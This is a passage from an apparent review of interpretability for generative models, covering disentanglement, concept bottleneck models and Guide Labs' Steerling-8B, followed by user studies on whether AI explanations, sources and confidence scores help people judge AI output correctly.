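Her argument is harder to apply to generative models because a single pixel means very little and a short list of rules can't generate a paragraph. Developers first need meaningful quantities for the model to work with, which they can either choose in advance or let the network find.

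### Letting the network find them

InfoGAN, an image generator from 2016, takes the first approach. It has a generator G that makes images and a discriminator D that tries to tell them from real ones. The generator's input consists of random noise z and a short code c. Ordinary training gives the generator no reason to use c in an orderly way, so the developers added a term for mutual information, which measures how much an image reveals about its code. Training looks for

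min over G, max over D: V(D, G) − λ I(c; G(z, c))

where V measures how well the discriminator does, I is the mutual information and λ sets its weight. If c has ten equally likely values, I is log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, when the image always reveals the code, and 0 when it reveals nothing. Calculating I exactly is impractical, so another network guesses the code from the image, and its success provides a lower bound.

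For handwritten digits, the developers used one code with ten values and two continuous codes. The ten values largely matched the digits 0 to 9, with an error rate of about 5%. The continuous codes controlled slant and stroke width. The network learned to separate these factors without instruction. Researchers call this separation disentanglement.

But the images alone could not have guaranteed this result. In 2019, Francesco Locatello and colleagues proved that unsupervised disentanglement is impossible without extra assumptions about the model and the data. For example, suppose slant s and width w vary independently, and each follows the same bell curve centred on zero. Now define

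a = (s + w) / √2 and b = (s − w) / √2

The values a and b also vary independently and follow the same bell curve, so a generator controlled by them could produce the same images with the same frequency. But changing a would alter both slant and width. The researchers also trained more than 12,000 models and found that the random starting point and the settings often mattered more than the method.

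### Concept bottlenecks

Labels are one way to supply the missing information. In a concept bottleneck model, which Koh and colleagues introduced for classifiers in 2020, the network first estimates a set of named concepts and then predicts the answer from those alone. A clinic's classifier might estimate "lasted for weeks" at 0.9 and "severe pain" at 0.1, and calculate urgency as

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.53

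A nurse who knows that the pain is severe can change 0.1 to 1, which raises the score to 1.25. Training needs a correct label for every concept as well as for the answer.

No list of concepts covers everything in an image or a text. Concept bottleneck generative models therefore add a second channel for whatever the list leaves out, as Madsen and colleagues describe, with a training penalty that discourages the two channels from carrying the same information. Early concept bottleneck language models used small sets of concepts for particular tasks, such as "sport" and "business" for sorting news, but a general-purpose model needs far more concepts.

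### How Steerling-8B works

Guide Labs released Steerling-8B, a language model with about 8 billion parameters, in February 2026, and a technical report followed in June. The model writes by filling in blanks. In the company's benchmark tests, it started with a block of 64 blanks, filled the one it was most confident about, and repeated this until the block was complete.

The company first had to label the training data. A language model wrote free-form tags for 44 million passages, and software grouped 14 million different tags into 33,732 concepts, which range from Mediterranean cuisine to sarcasm. Another model then applied these concepts to 11 billion passages. In a blind test, people saw the characteristic words of a concept and rated possible names for it from 1 to 5. The automatically generated names averaged 3.98, compared with 3.50 for names written by other people and 2.72 or less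 for names of similar but different concepts.

The labels apply to whole passages, so training has to work out which tokens express each concept. If kₜ is the model's probability that token t expresses a concept, the chance that at least one token in the passage does is

1 − (1 − k₁)(1 − k₂) … (1 − kₙ)

For a passage of three tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0, this gives 0.6. Training pushes the result towards 1 if the passage has the label and towards 0 if it doesn't.

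In an ordinary language model, the last layer produces a list of numbers h, called the hidden state, and the output layer turns it into a score for every possible token. Steerling-8B first splits the hidden state into three parts:

h = known concepts + discovered concepts + remainder

The model has 33,732 known concepts, which have labels, and 101,196 "discovered" concepts, whose meanings nobody set in advance. Each concept has a direction, which stays fixed after training, and an activation between 0 and 1, which varies from token to token. The first two parts of the sum are the concepts' directions multiplied by their activations, and the remainder is whatever the concepts don't capture.

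During training, the model learns to predict text, detect the labelled concepts, use the discovered concepts to represent what the labelled ones miss, and keep the two groups from overlapping. Training also removes parts of the remainder at random so that the model relies on it less.

The output layer only multiplies and adds, so each token's score is exactly the sum of separate contributions. A concept contributes

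activation × (direction · token vector)

where the dot works as it does in a probe, and the token vector is the output layer's own list of numbers for that token.

Suppose the model is completing "You should see a …", and that "persistent symptoms" has an activation of 0.6. If its direction gives 3 with the vector for "doctor" and 0.5 with the vector for "pharmacist", it contributes 1.8 and 0.3. With invented numbers for the rest, the scores might be:

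| Source | "doctor" | "pharmacist" |
|---|---|---|
| Known: persistent symptoms | 1.8 | 0.3 |
| Known: over-the-counter medicines | 0.2 | 1.1 |
| Discovered: unnamed | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Remainder | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Total | 3.4 | 2.6 |

Each option's probability is proportional to e raised to its score. If these were the only two options, "doctor" would have a probability of 69%. Setting the activation of "persistent symptoms" to 0 would reduce the scores to 1.6 and 2.3, which would lower the probability of "doctor" to 33%. Raising the activation to 1 would increase the probability to 86%.

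Madsen and colleagues steer the model less directly, by adding a concept's direction to the hidden state at several earlier layers, so the effect also depends on what the later layers do with it. To suppress a concept, they subtract its direction at those layers and lower the scores of the tokens it favours. They leave other tokens alone because simple subtraction also raises the scores of tokens that the concept opposes. For example, suppressing a concept about publishing by simple subtraction promoted unrelated words such as "breakpoints".

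At most 32 known and 128 discovered concepts contribute to each token. A reply of 200 tokens could still involve 32,000 contributions, so the developers add them up by passage and rank the results.

### Tracing to the prompt and the training data

To trace an output to the prompt, software measures how the score changes as each prompt token moves in small steps from a blank to its real value. Blanking out words usually creates unnatural text, but Steerling-8B was trained on text full of blanks, so it is better suited to this test. The steps between a blank and a real token don't occur in training, though, so they could still give misleading results.

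Software traces the model's output to its training data by similarity. A separate model converted each of the 11 billion training passages into a list of 1,024 numbers. The software converts the output into the same form and retrieves the closest passages. Unlike influence functions, this method does not estimate what would change if a passage were missing from training, and Madsen and colleagues say it is not a causal account.

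Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) makes the stronger claim that the method traces outputs to the documents that "shaped" them. One of its examples pairs the statement that Barack Obama was the 44th US president with pages about Abraham Lincoln. The pages cover a similar subject, but the model is unlikely to have learned the fact about Obama from them.

### What readability costs

All the performance figures in this table come from the company's report. The company took most of the other models' scores from their developers or other published evaluations. Compute is relative to Steerling-8B, and scores are average percentages.

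| Model | Training compute | Base model, seven benchmarks | After instruction tuning, six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 1 | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | about 2 | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | about 2 | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | about 2 | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | about 4 | 67.3 | 51.7 |
| Gemma 1 7B | about 5 | 60.4 | not given |
| LLaMA3 8B | about 16 | 60.0 | 55.4 |

Madsen and colleagues describe Steerling-8B's base model as within about 10% of the others on average, which is roughly right. But after instruction tuning, Steerling-8B's average is 26% below the mean of the other five models. LLaDA, which also generates text by filling in blanks and used only about twice the compute, scores 21 points higher than Steerling-8B.

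The model's training, rather than its concepts, may explain its weaker results. The developers say they hid too much of the text late in training, after which the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by about a quarter from its peak. The training data also contained little mathematics or code. Further training improved the results but could not make up for all the differences in data and compute.

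A fairer test compares models that differ only in whether they have the concept module. The company trained such pairs over a thousandfold range of compute, for both ordinary next-token models and models that fill in blanks, and found a small gap that did not grow with scale. Three of the developers had already called this gap a "fixed tax" in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025).

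This is good evidence against a steeply rising performance penalty, but the paired models were much smaller than Steerling-8B. The smallest ones with concepts were also unusually handicapped because the module took up about 89% of their parameters, compared with 4% in Steerling-8B. Their poor results make the larger models' improvement look steeper.

The smaller models predicted the 8-billion-parameter model's performance fairly well. Its loss was 2.72, compared with a forecast of 2.61, which means it gave the correct tokens roughly 10% less probability than expected.

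In *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026), Guide Labs also measured four aspects of readability, all of which improved with more compute. Larger models were mainly better at detecting concepts and separating known concepts from discovered ones, while more data mainly brought each concept's meaning closer to its label.

The results for keeping the two groups apart are less encouraging than the company suggests. Steerling-8B scored 1.55 on the company's measure of overlap, where lower is better. The company reports this as better than expected because the forecast from total compute was 2.16, but its more detailed forecast, which treats model size and data separately, was 0.62. After instruction tuning, the overlap rose to 2.86.

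### Do the concepts explain the output?

Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), the June version of the technical report, sets five conditions for built-in explanations:

- Nativeness: the concepts are part of the computation that produces the output.
- Agreement: an explanation correctly predicts what happens when someone changes a concept or an input, within a stated tolerance.
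- Validity: training has covered that kind of change.
- Interpretation: the human description of each concept is accurate.
- Coverage: the concepts account for at least a stated share of the prediction, and the explanation reports the rest.

The exact arithmetic doesn't show that Steerling-8B meets the last two. The remainder is by definition whatever the concepts leave out, so the parts would add up even if every concept had a random direction and a meaningless name.

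For coverage, Madsen and colleagues report that known and discovered concepts together account for 88% of the size of the scores, or 89% after instruction tuning. In the invented example, concepts account for 2.9 of the 3.4 points for "doctor" (85%), but known concepts account for only 2.0 (59%). A high total could therefore include a large contribution from concepts that nobody named in advance.

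Some discovered concepts are easy to recognise, such as British spelling and broken Unicode characters in Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026). Researchers name each concept after it is discovered, by looking at which tokens it promotes most strongly. On a coherence score calculated from the model's representations, discovered concepts mostly scored 0.20–0.30, and known ones 0.35–0.45. Locatello and colleagues' proof is a reason for caution about discovered concepts, because without labels the same information can often be divided up in several ways.

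The remainder could also carry important information. *Steerling-8B* (Guide Labs, 2026) reports that removing it from the trained model had only a small effect on several benchmarks. But a smaller model trained without a remainder levelled off at about 31% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation from four options, compared with 36% for the version with a remainder. Guessing would score 25%, so almost half of the gain over guessing disappeared. Ismail and colleagues had described a design without a remainder in 2025, but the company went back to including one because of this drop in accuracy.

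A concept can also carry information that its label doesn't mention, which is called concept leakage. Guide Labs gives the example of a concept labelled "sports" that also encodes gender. In a health chatbot, "persistent symptoms" might also encode the patient's age. The concept's calculated contribution would be correct, but a reader would not learn that age had affected the advice.

To limit leakage, the developers often replaced the model's estimates of known concepts with the correct labels during training. When they phased this out completely in a smaller model, the match between concepts and labels fell from about 3.7 to 2.6 on a five-point scale. They also phased it out in the final stages of training Steerling-8B, where the match was still about 3.8. This suggests that the labels are useful, but a label can fit a concept's most typical words and still omit something else the concept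 encodes.

### Does changing a concept change the output?

A forum post about the release, *Steerling-8B*, raises the more basic objection that a model trained to look readable may learn to display the right concepts without using them to decide what to write. The concepts do contribute to the final scores, but the layers before them could have already determined the answer, and the named concepts could matter less than their labels suggest.

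Steering experiments test this more directly. Madsen and colleagues tried to steer text towards 72 randomly chosen concepts and had a language model rate the results from 0 to 2. Before any special training, steering scored 1.07 for the presence of the concept and 0.97 for the quality of the text. Describing the concept in the prompt scored 0.91 for presence and 1.59 for quality. Steering often failed with rarer concepts, and roughly a third of concepts never became active at any strength.

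After the developers trained the model on examples with injected concepts, the steering scores rose to 1.25 and 1.06. The concepts can therefore control the output to some extent, but training the model to recognise them did not make that control reliable.

In another test by Guide Labs, controlling concepts reduced harmful responses from 80% to 29%. The company did this partly by copying the pattern of activations from a refusal, "I cannot help with that", into the response to a harmful prompt. This shows that the activations affect the output. It is weaker evidence that any single concept does what its name suggests, because copying a whole pattern could work even if the names were wrong.

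Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, ran an outside test with 400 medical cases, of which 144 involved a hazard that needed attention. Steerling-8B detected 51 of these. The researchers then tried to correct its mistakes on the cases written by a doctor, by changing the activations of the 20 concepts most closely associated with each type of hazard:

| Change | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
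|---|---|---|
| Set hazard concepts to 0 | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Set random concepts to 0 | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |

The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.84). Setting hazard concepts to 0 also worked best among the settings that gave every chosen concept the same value, although it should make a model less likely to notice a hazard if the concepts work as their names suggest. In the same study, steering an ordinary model, Qwen 2.5 7B, with a direction found after training corrected 19 of 79 missed hazards and lost only 4 of 65 correct detections. On this task, the built-in concepts were therefore no better for correcting errors than a post-hoc method, though the two models differ in other ways.

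The result is limited because Basu and colleagues tested an early release and counted a hazard as detected only if the response contained certain keywords. They also replaced activations in the concept module, whereas the company's current method steers the model at earlier layers.

They also take the fact that 99.92% of activations were below 0.01 as evidence that the concepts contribute little. But the remaining 0.08% of 33,732 concepts is still about 27 per case, and those few could account for most of a score. The failed correction is stronger evidence. Repeating the test on the instruction-tuned model with the newer steering method would show whether the problem remains.

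### Fewer connections, or more checkpoints

Steerling-8B uses named concepts only at the end of its computation. Its earlier layers are as hard to interpret as those of any other model. In 2025, researchers at OpenAI tried to make the whole network simpler. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, with nearly all the connections between units set to zero. They then removed every unit that wasn't needed for a simple task, such as closing a piece of quoted text in computer code with the right kind of quotation mark.

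The circuits that remained were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar loss, and people could follow some of them step by step. Such circuits can explain how the model gets from the input to the answer, which a final layer of concepts can't. But nobody assigns meanings to the units in advance, so researchers still have to work out what they represent. The method also needs much more compute than ordinary training, and the researchers had not managed to keep circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero connections.

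Yang (2026), in *Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models*, proposes placing several readable checkpoints inside a model's computation. Each would hold a value that people can understand and change, and the rest of the model would have to use that value. Ordinary neural networks would handle the computation between checkpoints. If a company used such a system to process refunds, for example, one checkpoint could hold the refund amount, and an employee could correct it before the system paid the customer.

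Yang argues that a single layer of concepts shows only one moment in a longer computation, so it can't show which step caused a bad output. Requiring every part of the model to be readable would be too strict, because it would rule out superposition. Placing concept layers at several points in the model would be a compromise.

The proposal is reasonable for tasks with clear steps, but Yang reports no experiments. The paper cites Basu and colleagues' study as evidence that one layer is not enough. That study tested whether changing concepts corrects errors, not whether more checkpoints would help. A readable refund amount also doesn't explain how the preceding neural network computed it.

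Yang identifies three obstacles. Nobody has a set of symbols that covers everything a language model can discuss, and the Cyc project, which began building one by hand in the 1980s, shows how hard that is. Existing methods for combining symbols with neural networks mostly follow fixed procedures for particular tasks. Developers would also have to decide which knowledge follows exact rules, like the syntax of a programming language, and which depends on similarity, like whether two words mean nearly the same thing.

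### How far behind the frontier?

Steerling-8B is far behind frontier models. Its instruction-tuned version scores between LLaMA2 7B and DeepSeek 7B, two small models from 2023. On GPQA, a set of difficult four-choice science questions, it scores 29.5%, while random guessing would score 25%.

Madsen and colleagues think that a readable frontier model is feasible, partly because the concept module would make up less than 1% of its parameters. Their evidence supports trying to build one, but it comes from one 8-billion-parameter model and many smaller ones. They also stopped training after instruction tuning, without using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. Such rewards could change what a concept represents while its label stays the same, so developers would have to recheck the labels afterward.

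## Do explanations help people judge what generative AI tells them?

An explanation of the heartburn advice should make the woman more likely to follow it if it is right and to ignore it if it is wrong. Researchers call this appropriate reliance. Accepting a wrong output is overreliance, and rejecting a right one is underreliance.

Suppose a chatbot answers 100 health questions, 60 of them correctly, and users decide whether to accept each answer. In this invented example, adding explanations changes their decisions:

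| | Accepted, no explanation | Rejected, no explanation | Accepted, with explanation | Rejected, with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 right answers | 40 | 20 | 50 | 10 |
| 40 wrong answers | 16 | 24 | 28 | 12 |

Users accept 78 answers instead of 56, so they would probably say in a survey that they trust the chatbot more. But they make 62 good decisions instead of 64, because they accept 12 more wrong answers and only 10 more right ones.

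Fok and Weld (2023) point out in *In Search of Verifiability* that counting good decisions is possible only once the outcome is clear, and that a sensible choice can end up counted as a mistake. Someone who is right 60% of the time should defer to a system that is right 99.999% of the time, even though the system will occasionally fail. Fok and Weld would call reliance appropriate when people accept advice from a system they can expect to do better than themselves. Experimenters usually use the simpler count because they know the right answers in advance.

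People's trust in AI, which is an attitude, does not always match their reliance on it, which is a behaviour. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that shows the evidence for each claim in an answer about research papers. Participants' trust fell by 0.44 standard deviations, but their reliance did not change significantly. In interviews for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students said they trusted teaching staff more than AI but relied more on AI. People may even trust the worse source more. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory with a language model. They reported more trust in AI when the model had argued for the theory than when it had argued against it.

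People can also rely too little on AI. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites evidence that some people hesitate to accept predictions from models that are substantially more accurate than humans, even when the predictions come with explanations.

### Explanations, sources and contradictions

In one of the larger experiments, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people eight factual questions, each with two possible answers, along with replies from a fictional assistant called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Some replies included an explanation, some three links, and some both.

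Kim and colleagues use "explanation" to mean details offered in support of the answer, whether or not they describe how the model reached it. The last column below averages the results for right and wrong answers.

| Reply contained | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Final answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
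| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Explanations made people agree more with the AI's answers, whether those answers were right or wrong. Sources made people agree more with right answers and less with wrong ones. Accuracy was low throughout because the researchers chose questions that fewer than half of pilot participants got right.

The best format depends on how often the assistant is right. If Theta had been right 90% of the time and people had reacted the same way, their final answers would have been correct 69% of the time with sources, 72% with an explanation and 74% with both. When a system is very accurate, the benefit of people accepting more right answers can outweigh the harm of them accepting a few more wrong ones, although that harm may be serious when the subject is health.

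Most participants, 189 of 308, never opened a link. When Theta was wrong, people who opened one got the answer right 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who didn't. The links may not account for all of that difference, because careful people may be more likely to click. The links in this experiment were also real and mostly accurate, whereas the pages that chatbots cite often don't support the chatbots' claims. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites research in which citations raised trust even when they only weakly supported the claims.

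Contradictions in explanations helped people notice errors. One of Theta's replies included the claim that more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, but it also gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. People agreed with 70% of the wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves, compared with 83% of those whose explanations were consistent. Only three explanations contained contradictions, so other features of those three questions could partly account for the difference.

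### Convincing arguments for wrong answers

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) had found a similar problem with GPT-3.5 in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*. They asked 80 people, in five groups of 16, to judge whether difficult claims based on Wikipedia were true. The table shows how often people judged correctly, depending on whether the model's explanation reached the right verdict. The claims are split the same way for groups that didn't see the explanation.

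| Help given | Model's verdict right | Model's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 49% |
| Ten Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| Model's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Arguments for and against | 73% | 56% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |

Overall accuracy was 74% with explanations, 73% with passages and 59% without help. People took about one minute per claim with explanations and two and a half with passages. People who read a wrong explanation did worse than people with no help, even though explanations look like the better tool on average. GPT-3.5's own verdicts were right 78% of the time, so accepting all of them would have been slightly more accurate than reading the explanations and deciding.

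Showing people arguments for both sides made them less likely to accept wrong verdicts but more likely to doubt right ones. The model could also invent evidence for the false side. When asked to support a claim that a baseball manager ranked third for wins, it presented that ranking as fact, although he ranked fifth.

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) repeated the comparison with DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. They gave high-school graduates exam problems in maths, physics and chemistry that most could not solve. Each of the 125 participants saw four right and four wrong answers, and earned a bonus for judging them correctly.

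| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |

In Palod and colleagues' study, people who saw full reasoning could tell right answers from wrong ones as well as people who saw arguments for and against. People who saw a summary also accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones than people who saw no explanation. These results don't support the paper's claim that only the arguments for and against improved this ability.

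The differences are also uncertain. Each group made about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so the standard error of a difference between two groups is about 7 percentage points. That is roughly the size of the gap between the group given arguments for both sides (46.9%) and the group given no explanation (54.2%). The paper's main text reports no significance tests.

People's helpfulness ratings were misleading. People rated the one-sided argument helpful in 83% of cases and the full reasoning in only 57%. When they found the full reasoning helpful, they accepted 87% of answers and judged 56% correctly. When they didn't, they accepted 36% and judged 67% correctly. A company that chose explanations based on users' helpfulness ratings could therefore choose the ones that make users less critical.

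In an Australian experiment, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026, *To Believe or Not To Believe*) asked people to check details that a model had supposedly extracted from science news articles, such as where a study took place. About 30% of the details were wrong. Participants saw the full article, its three most relevant paragraphs, or a model's explanation of why the detail was right. The paragraphs and the explanations both saved time. Accuracy with the paragraphs was similar to accuracy with the full article, but people who read explanations missed more errors. The model had made no mistakes on these articles, so the researchers had it write plausible false answers. Real errors might be easier or harder to spot.

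### An explanation that did help

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that the value of an explanation depends on the task. In the first study, 27 people solved visual puzzles by working out the missing panel of a pattern. They answered alone, then could change their answer after seeing the AI's answer and again after seeing an explanation. Their accuracy was 37% alone, 50% after the AI's answer and 49% after the explanation. Their confidence hardly changed when they saw the AI's answer, but rose from 3.6 to 3.8 out of 5 after the explanation, even though their accuracy had not improved.

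A third study used logic questions from the US law school admission test, with 20 people in each of four groups. ChatGPT-5's answers were right for six of the ten questions:

| Shown with the AI's answer | Accepted when right | Corrected when wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
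| Probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

The model's explanations improved both kinds of decision, and people who read them did better than the AI alone, which scored 60%. Fok and Weld call this complementary performance: the person and the AI together outperform either alone. However, people still failed to correct more than half of the AI's errors.

A likely reason for the difference between the tasks is that a reader can check a verbal argument against the text of a logic question, but still has to work out whether a paragraph describes a visual pattern correctly.

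### How confident is the model?

Instead of giving reasons, a system can show how likely its answer is to be right. Developers have three common ways to get such a number:

- Token probabilities: software combines the probabilities of the words in the answer. The result can depend on the wording as well as the content.
- Agreement between samples: software asks the same question repeatedly. If eight of ten replies recommend a doctor, the confidence is 80%. This works with black-box access but costs ten replies, and a model that has learned a false fact may repeat it every time.
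- Stated confidence: the model writes a figure such as "90% sure". This is cheap, but the figure is itself generated text. Palod and colleagues cite research that found models often overconfident, particularly on specialised subjects.

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches the share of answers that are right. To measure this, researchers group answers by confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy. Suppose a model answers 100 questions:

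| Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 38 | 76% | 14 |
| 70% | 30 | 21 | 70% | 0 |
| 50% | 20 | 8 | 40% | 10 |

The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers:

0.5 × 14 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 10 = 9 points

A confidence score can have a low calibration error without being useful. This model is right 67% of the time, so it could get an error of zero by reporting 67% confidence for every answer, but that wouldn't help users tell which answers to doubt.

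Showing users the AI's confidence has had mixed results. Palod and colleagues describe a 2020 experiment with an older kind of AI, in which confidence scores brought people's trust closer to the system's accuracy but didn't improve their decisions. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) cites a finding that phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" make people less likely to accept wrong answers, though the effect depends on the wording. In the logic study by Cohen and colleagues, showing probabilities didn't help.

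On the visual puzzles, people who saw probabilities corrected 37.5% of the AI's errors, compared with 16.2% for people who read a language model's explanations. The differences between groups narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.055), and the two groups saw answers from different models. Cohen and colleagues also calculated that accuracy would have risen from 60.5% to 69.5% if software had accepted the AI's answer whenever its two highest probabilities were far enough apart, and kept the person's answer otherwise. The probabilities therefore seem to contain information that people didn't fully use, although the researchers worked out this rule after the experiment and haven't tested it on new participants.

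A model can also signal doubt by declining to answer. Testers can measure how often it guesses instead by taking the questions it did not answer correctly and counting how many it answered wrongly rather than declined.

This guessing rate differs from the share of answers that are wrong. For example, a model that gets 80 of 100 questions right and guesses on 60% of the rest gives 12 wrong answers out of 92. A model that gets 40 right and guesses on 10% of the rest gives 6 wrong answers out of 46. In both cases, 13% of the answers are wrong, but the first model declines to answer 8 questions and the second declines 54.

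### Seven explanations at once

Designers could combine several kinds of explanation and let users choose. In *Design Features for Explainable Generative AI (GenXAI) Systems in Knowledge-Intensive Service Work*, Reinhard, Li and colleagues (2026) built a prototype that does this for customer-support staff at a mobile phone company. It used GPT-4 and a collection of 191 help articles, forum posts and other entries. Support staff and managers took part in early workshops, but eight experienced users of generative AI tested the prototype, thinking aloud as they used it.

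| Feature | What testers said |
|---|---|
| Links to sources | Useful for checking, but forum posts seemed unreliable |
| Colour-coded phrases | Helpful, but the labels needed explaining |
| Similar cases | Cluttered and too long |
| Suggested prompts | Too close to the original question |
| Missing details that would change the answer | Hard to understand and repetitive |
| Confidence score | Always high, and could encourage blind trust |
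| Steps the system took | Well structured, but vague |

The confidence score can mislead people because it mainly measures whether the system found a page on the right subject, so it can be high when the answer is wrong. It came from cosine similarity, which compares two texts by the angle between the lists of numbers that represent them. A page about when to see a doctor for heartburn would closely match the woman's question whether it said three weeks or three months.

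Testers asked for explanations of the explanations, and several wanted to open features only when they needed them. Some also trusted an answer more if an alternative answer matched it, and suspected it was wrong if the two differed. This rule fails when a model repeats the same mistake. Reinhard and colleagues did not measure whether any feature improved people's decisions, so their results are more useful for finding design problems than for choosing between features.

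### What researchers usually measure

Controlled experiments with users are uncommon in this field. The Jyväskylä review, *Explainable Generative AI*, examined how 45 empirical studies evaluated their explanations. Metrics were the most common method, but many of them measured the model's performance rather than the quality of its explanations. For example, an accuracy score for a system that detects online harassment doesn't show whether the words the system highlights explain its decisions or help a moderator.

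Surveys of users were rare. Many studies relied on informal evidence, such as looking at a few examples, and the review lists 13 studies with unevaluated techniques. Two of these also appear among the evaluated studies, possibly because they covered more than one technique.

The review also says several studies consistently reported gains in trust, satisfaction and task performance when they added explanations. Higher trust and satisfaction are weak evidence that explanations help people judge AI output, since convincing explanations of wrong answers can raise both. A better study would include wrong outputs, count how many people accept them, and compare the result with that of a group that sees no explanations.

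### Why explanations persuade

People often judge an explanation by how it sounds, because checking it takes effort and knowledge they may lack. Kim and colleagues identify fluency as one cue people use, and warn that the qualities that make explanations clear and compelling may also cause overreliance. Developers train models on human preferences, which can reward long, satisfying replies. Fok and Weld write that the mere presence of an explanation can increase trust, and that people who see the AI's reasons before forming their own opinion can become anchored to its answer.

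Some people also mistake a justification for a record of how the model reached its answer. In an earlier study by Kim and colleagues, 16 people thought aloud while using ChatGPT, and nine of them treated its replies as at least somewhat faithful accounts of how it reached its answers. Someone who believes the model worked through the listed steps has a reason to trust the result, but the model could have written the same steps after reaching the answer.

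### When checking is cheaper than redoing the task

Fok and Weld argue that explanations can still improve decisions if they let people verify the answer. Their main example is a maze. If an AI says only that a route to the exit exists, a person has to solve the maze to check. If it draws the route, the person can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall.

A simple calculation shows when this saves time. Suppose redoing a task takes r minutes, checking the AI's answer takes c minutes, and the AI is right with probability p. If checking catches every error, a person who checks first and redoes only the failures spends an average of

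c + (1 − p) × r

minutes. This is less than r when c is less than p × r. With r = 10 and p = 0.8, checking saves time if it takes less than 8 minutes. A two-minute check would reduce the average from 10 minutes to 4.

Even an inaccurate AI can help people who can reliably check its advice. Fok and Weld imagine a person who classifies images with 80% accuracy and gets advice from an AI that is right only 10% of the time. If the person can always tell when the AI is right, their accuracy rises to 82%, because the AI correctly classifies some images they would have got wrong.

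By this standard, an explanation can help with a single decision even if it isn't faithful. The drawn route is useful even if the AI found it in some other way. Faithfulness matters more to a developer looking for a fault or to someone predicting how the system will behave next time.

Fok and Weld support their argument with a table of 29 results from earlier studies. They judged that the explanations enabled verification in five, all of which showed complementary performance. Of the other 24, three also showed complementary performance, but in those three people did as well with only the AI's answers and confidence scores. The pattern is striking, but they classified the explanations themselves and could have been influenced by knowing the results.

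The logic study by Cohen and colleagues shows why this classification is difficult. Its expert explanations came from an earlier experiment on logical reasoning, which Fok and Weld list among those whose explanations didn't let people verify the answer. The expert explanations raised accuracy by only 7 points, while ChatGPT-5's raised it by 24. How easily people can check an answer therefore seems to depend on how the explanation is written as well as on the task. A stronger test of the theory would measure how quickly and accurately people can check each explanation, then use those measurements to predict which explanations will improve their decisions.

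Verification also has limits. Checking a route through a maze can show whether that route works, but not whether another route would work or be shorter. Many decisions depend on facts nobody has yet, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan.

For the woman with heartburn, the most useful explanation is probably a short passage from the health service's page, with a link. She could quickly check whether it recommends seeing a doctor after three weeks, and quoting it in the reply would help the many people who never open links. She couldn't learn from it whether her heartburn has an unusual cause, only whether the chatbot has reported the general advice correctly.

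## What do the research agendas ask for, and what has been done?

Four publications set out what researchers should do next. Liao and Vaughan's 2023 agenda covers language models and the products built on them. Schneider listed twelve directions in 2024, and the Jyväskylä review, *Explainable Generative AI*, added a roadmap in January 2026. The newest agenda, *Effects of Explanations in Human-AI Interaction* (Reinhard et al., 2026), reviews 107 experiments on how people respond to AI explanations, mostly from older systems that support decisions or recommend products.

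| | Liao and Vaughan | Schneider | *Explainable Generative AI* | Reinhard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basis | Research on how people use AI | Survey of techniques | 63 papers | 107 user experiments |
| Old methods or new? | Open question | Both | Mainly new | Both |
| Explanations for different people | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Beyond one input and output | Products with several models and tools | Whole interactions, actions | Interactive explanations | Handing tasks to agents |
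| Evaluation | Judge by people's goals | Left out | Shared metrics and benchmarks | Experiments based on theory, long-term effects |

The clearest point of agreement among the agendas is that one explanation can't suit everybody. Liao and Vaughan contrast a novelist who edits with an AI tool and a public figure who worries about how an AI search engine describes her, though she may never have used it.

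### Adapt old methods or invent new ones?

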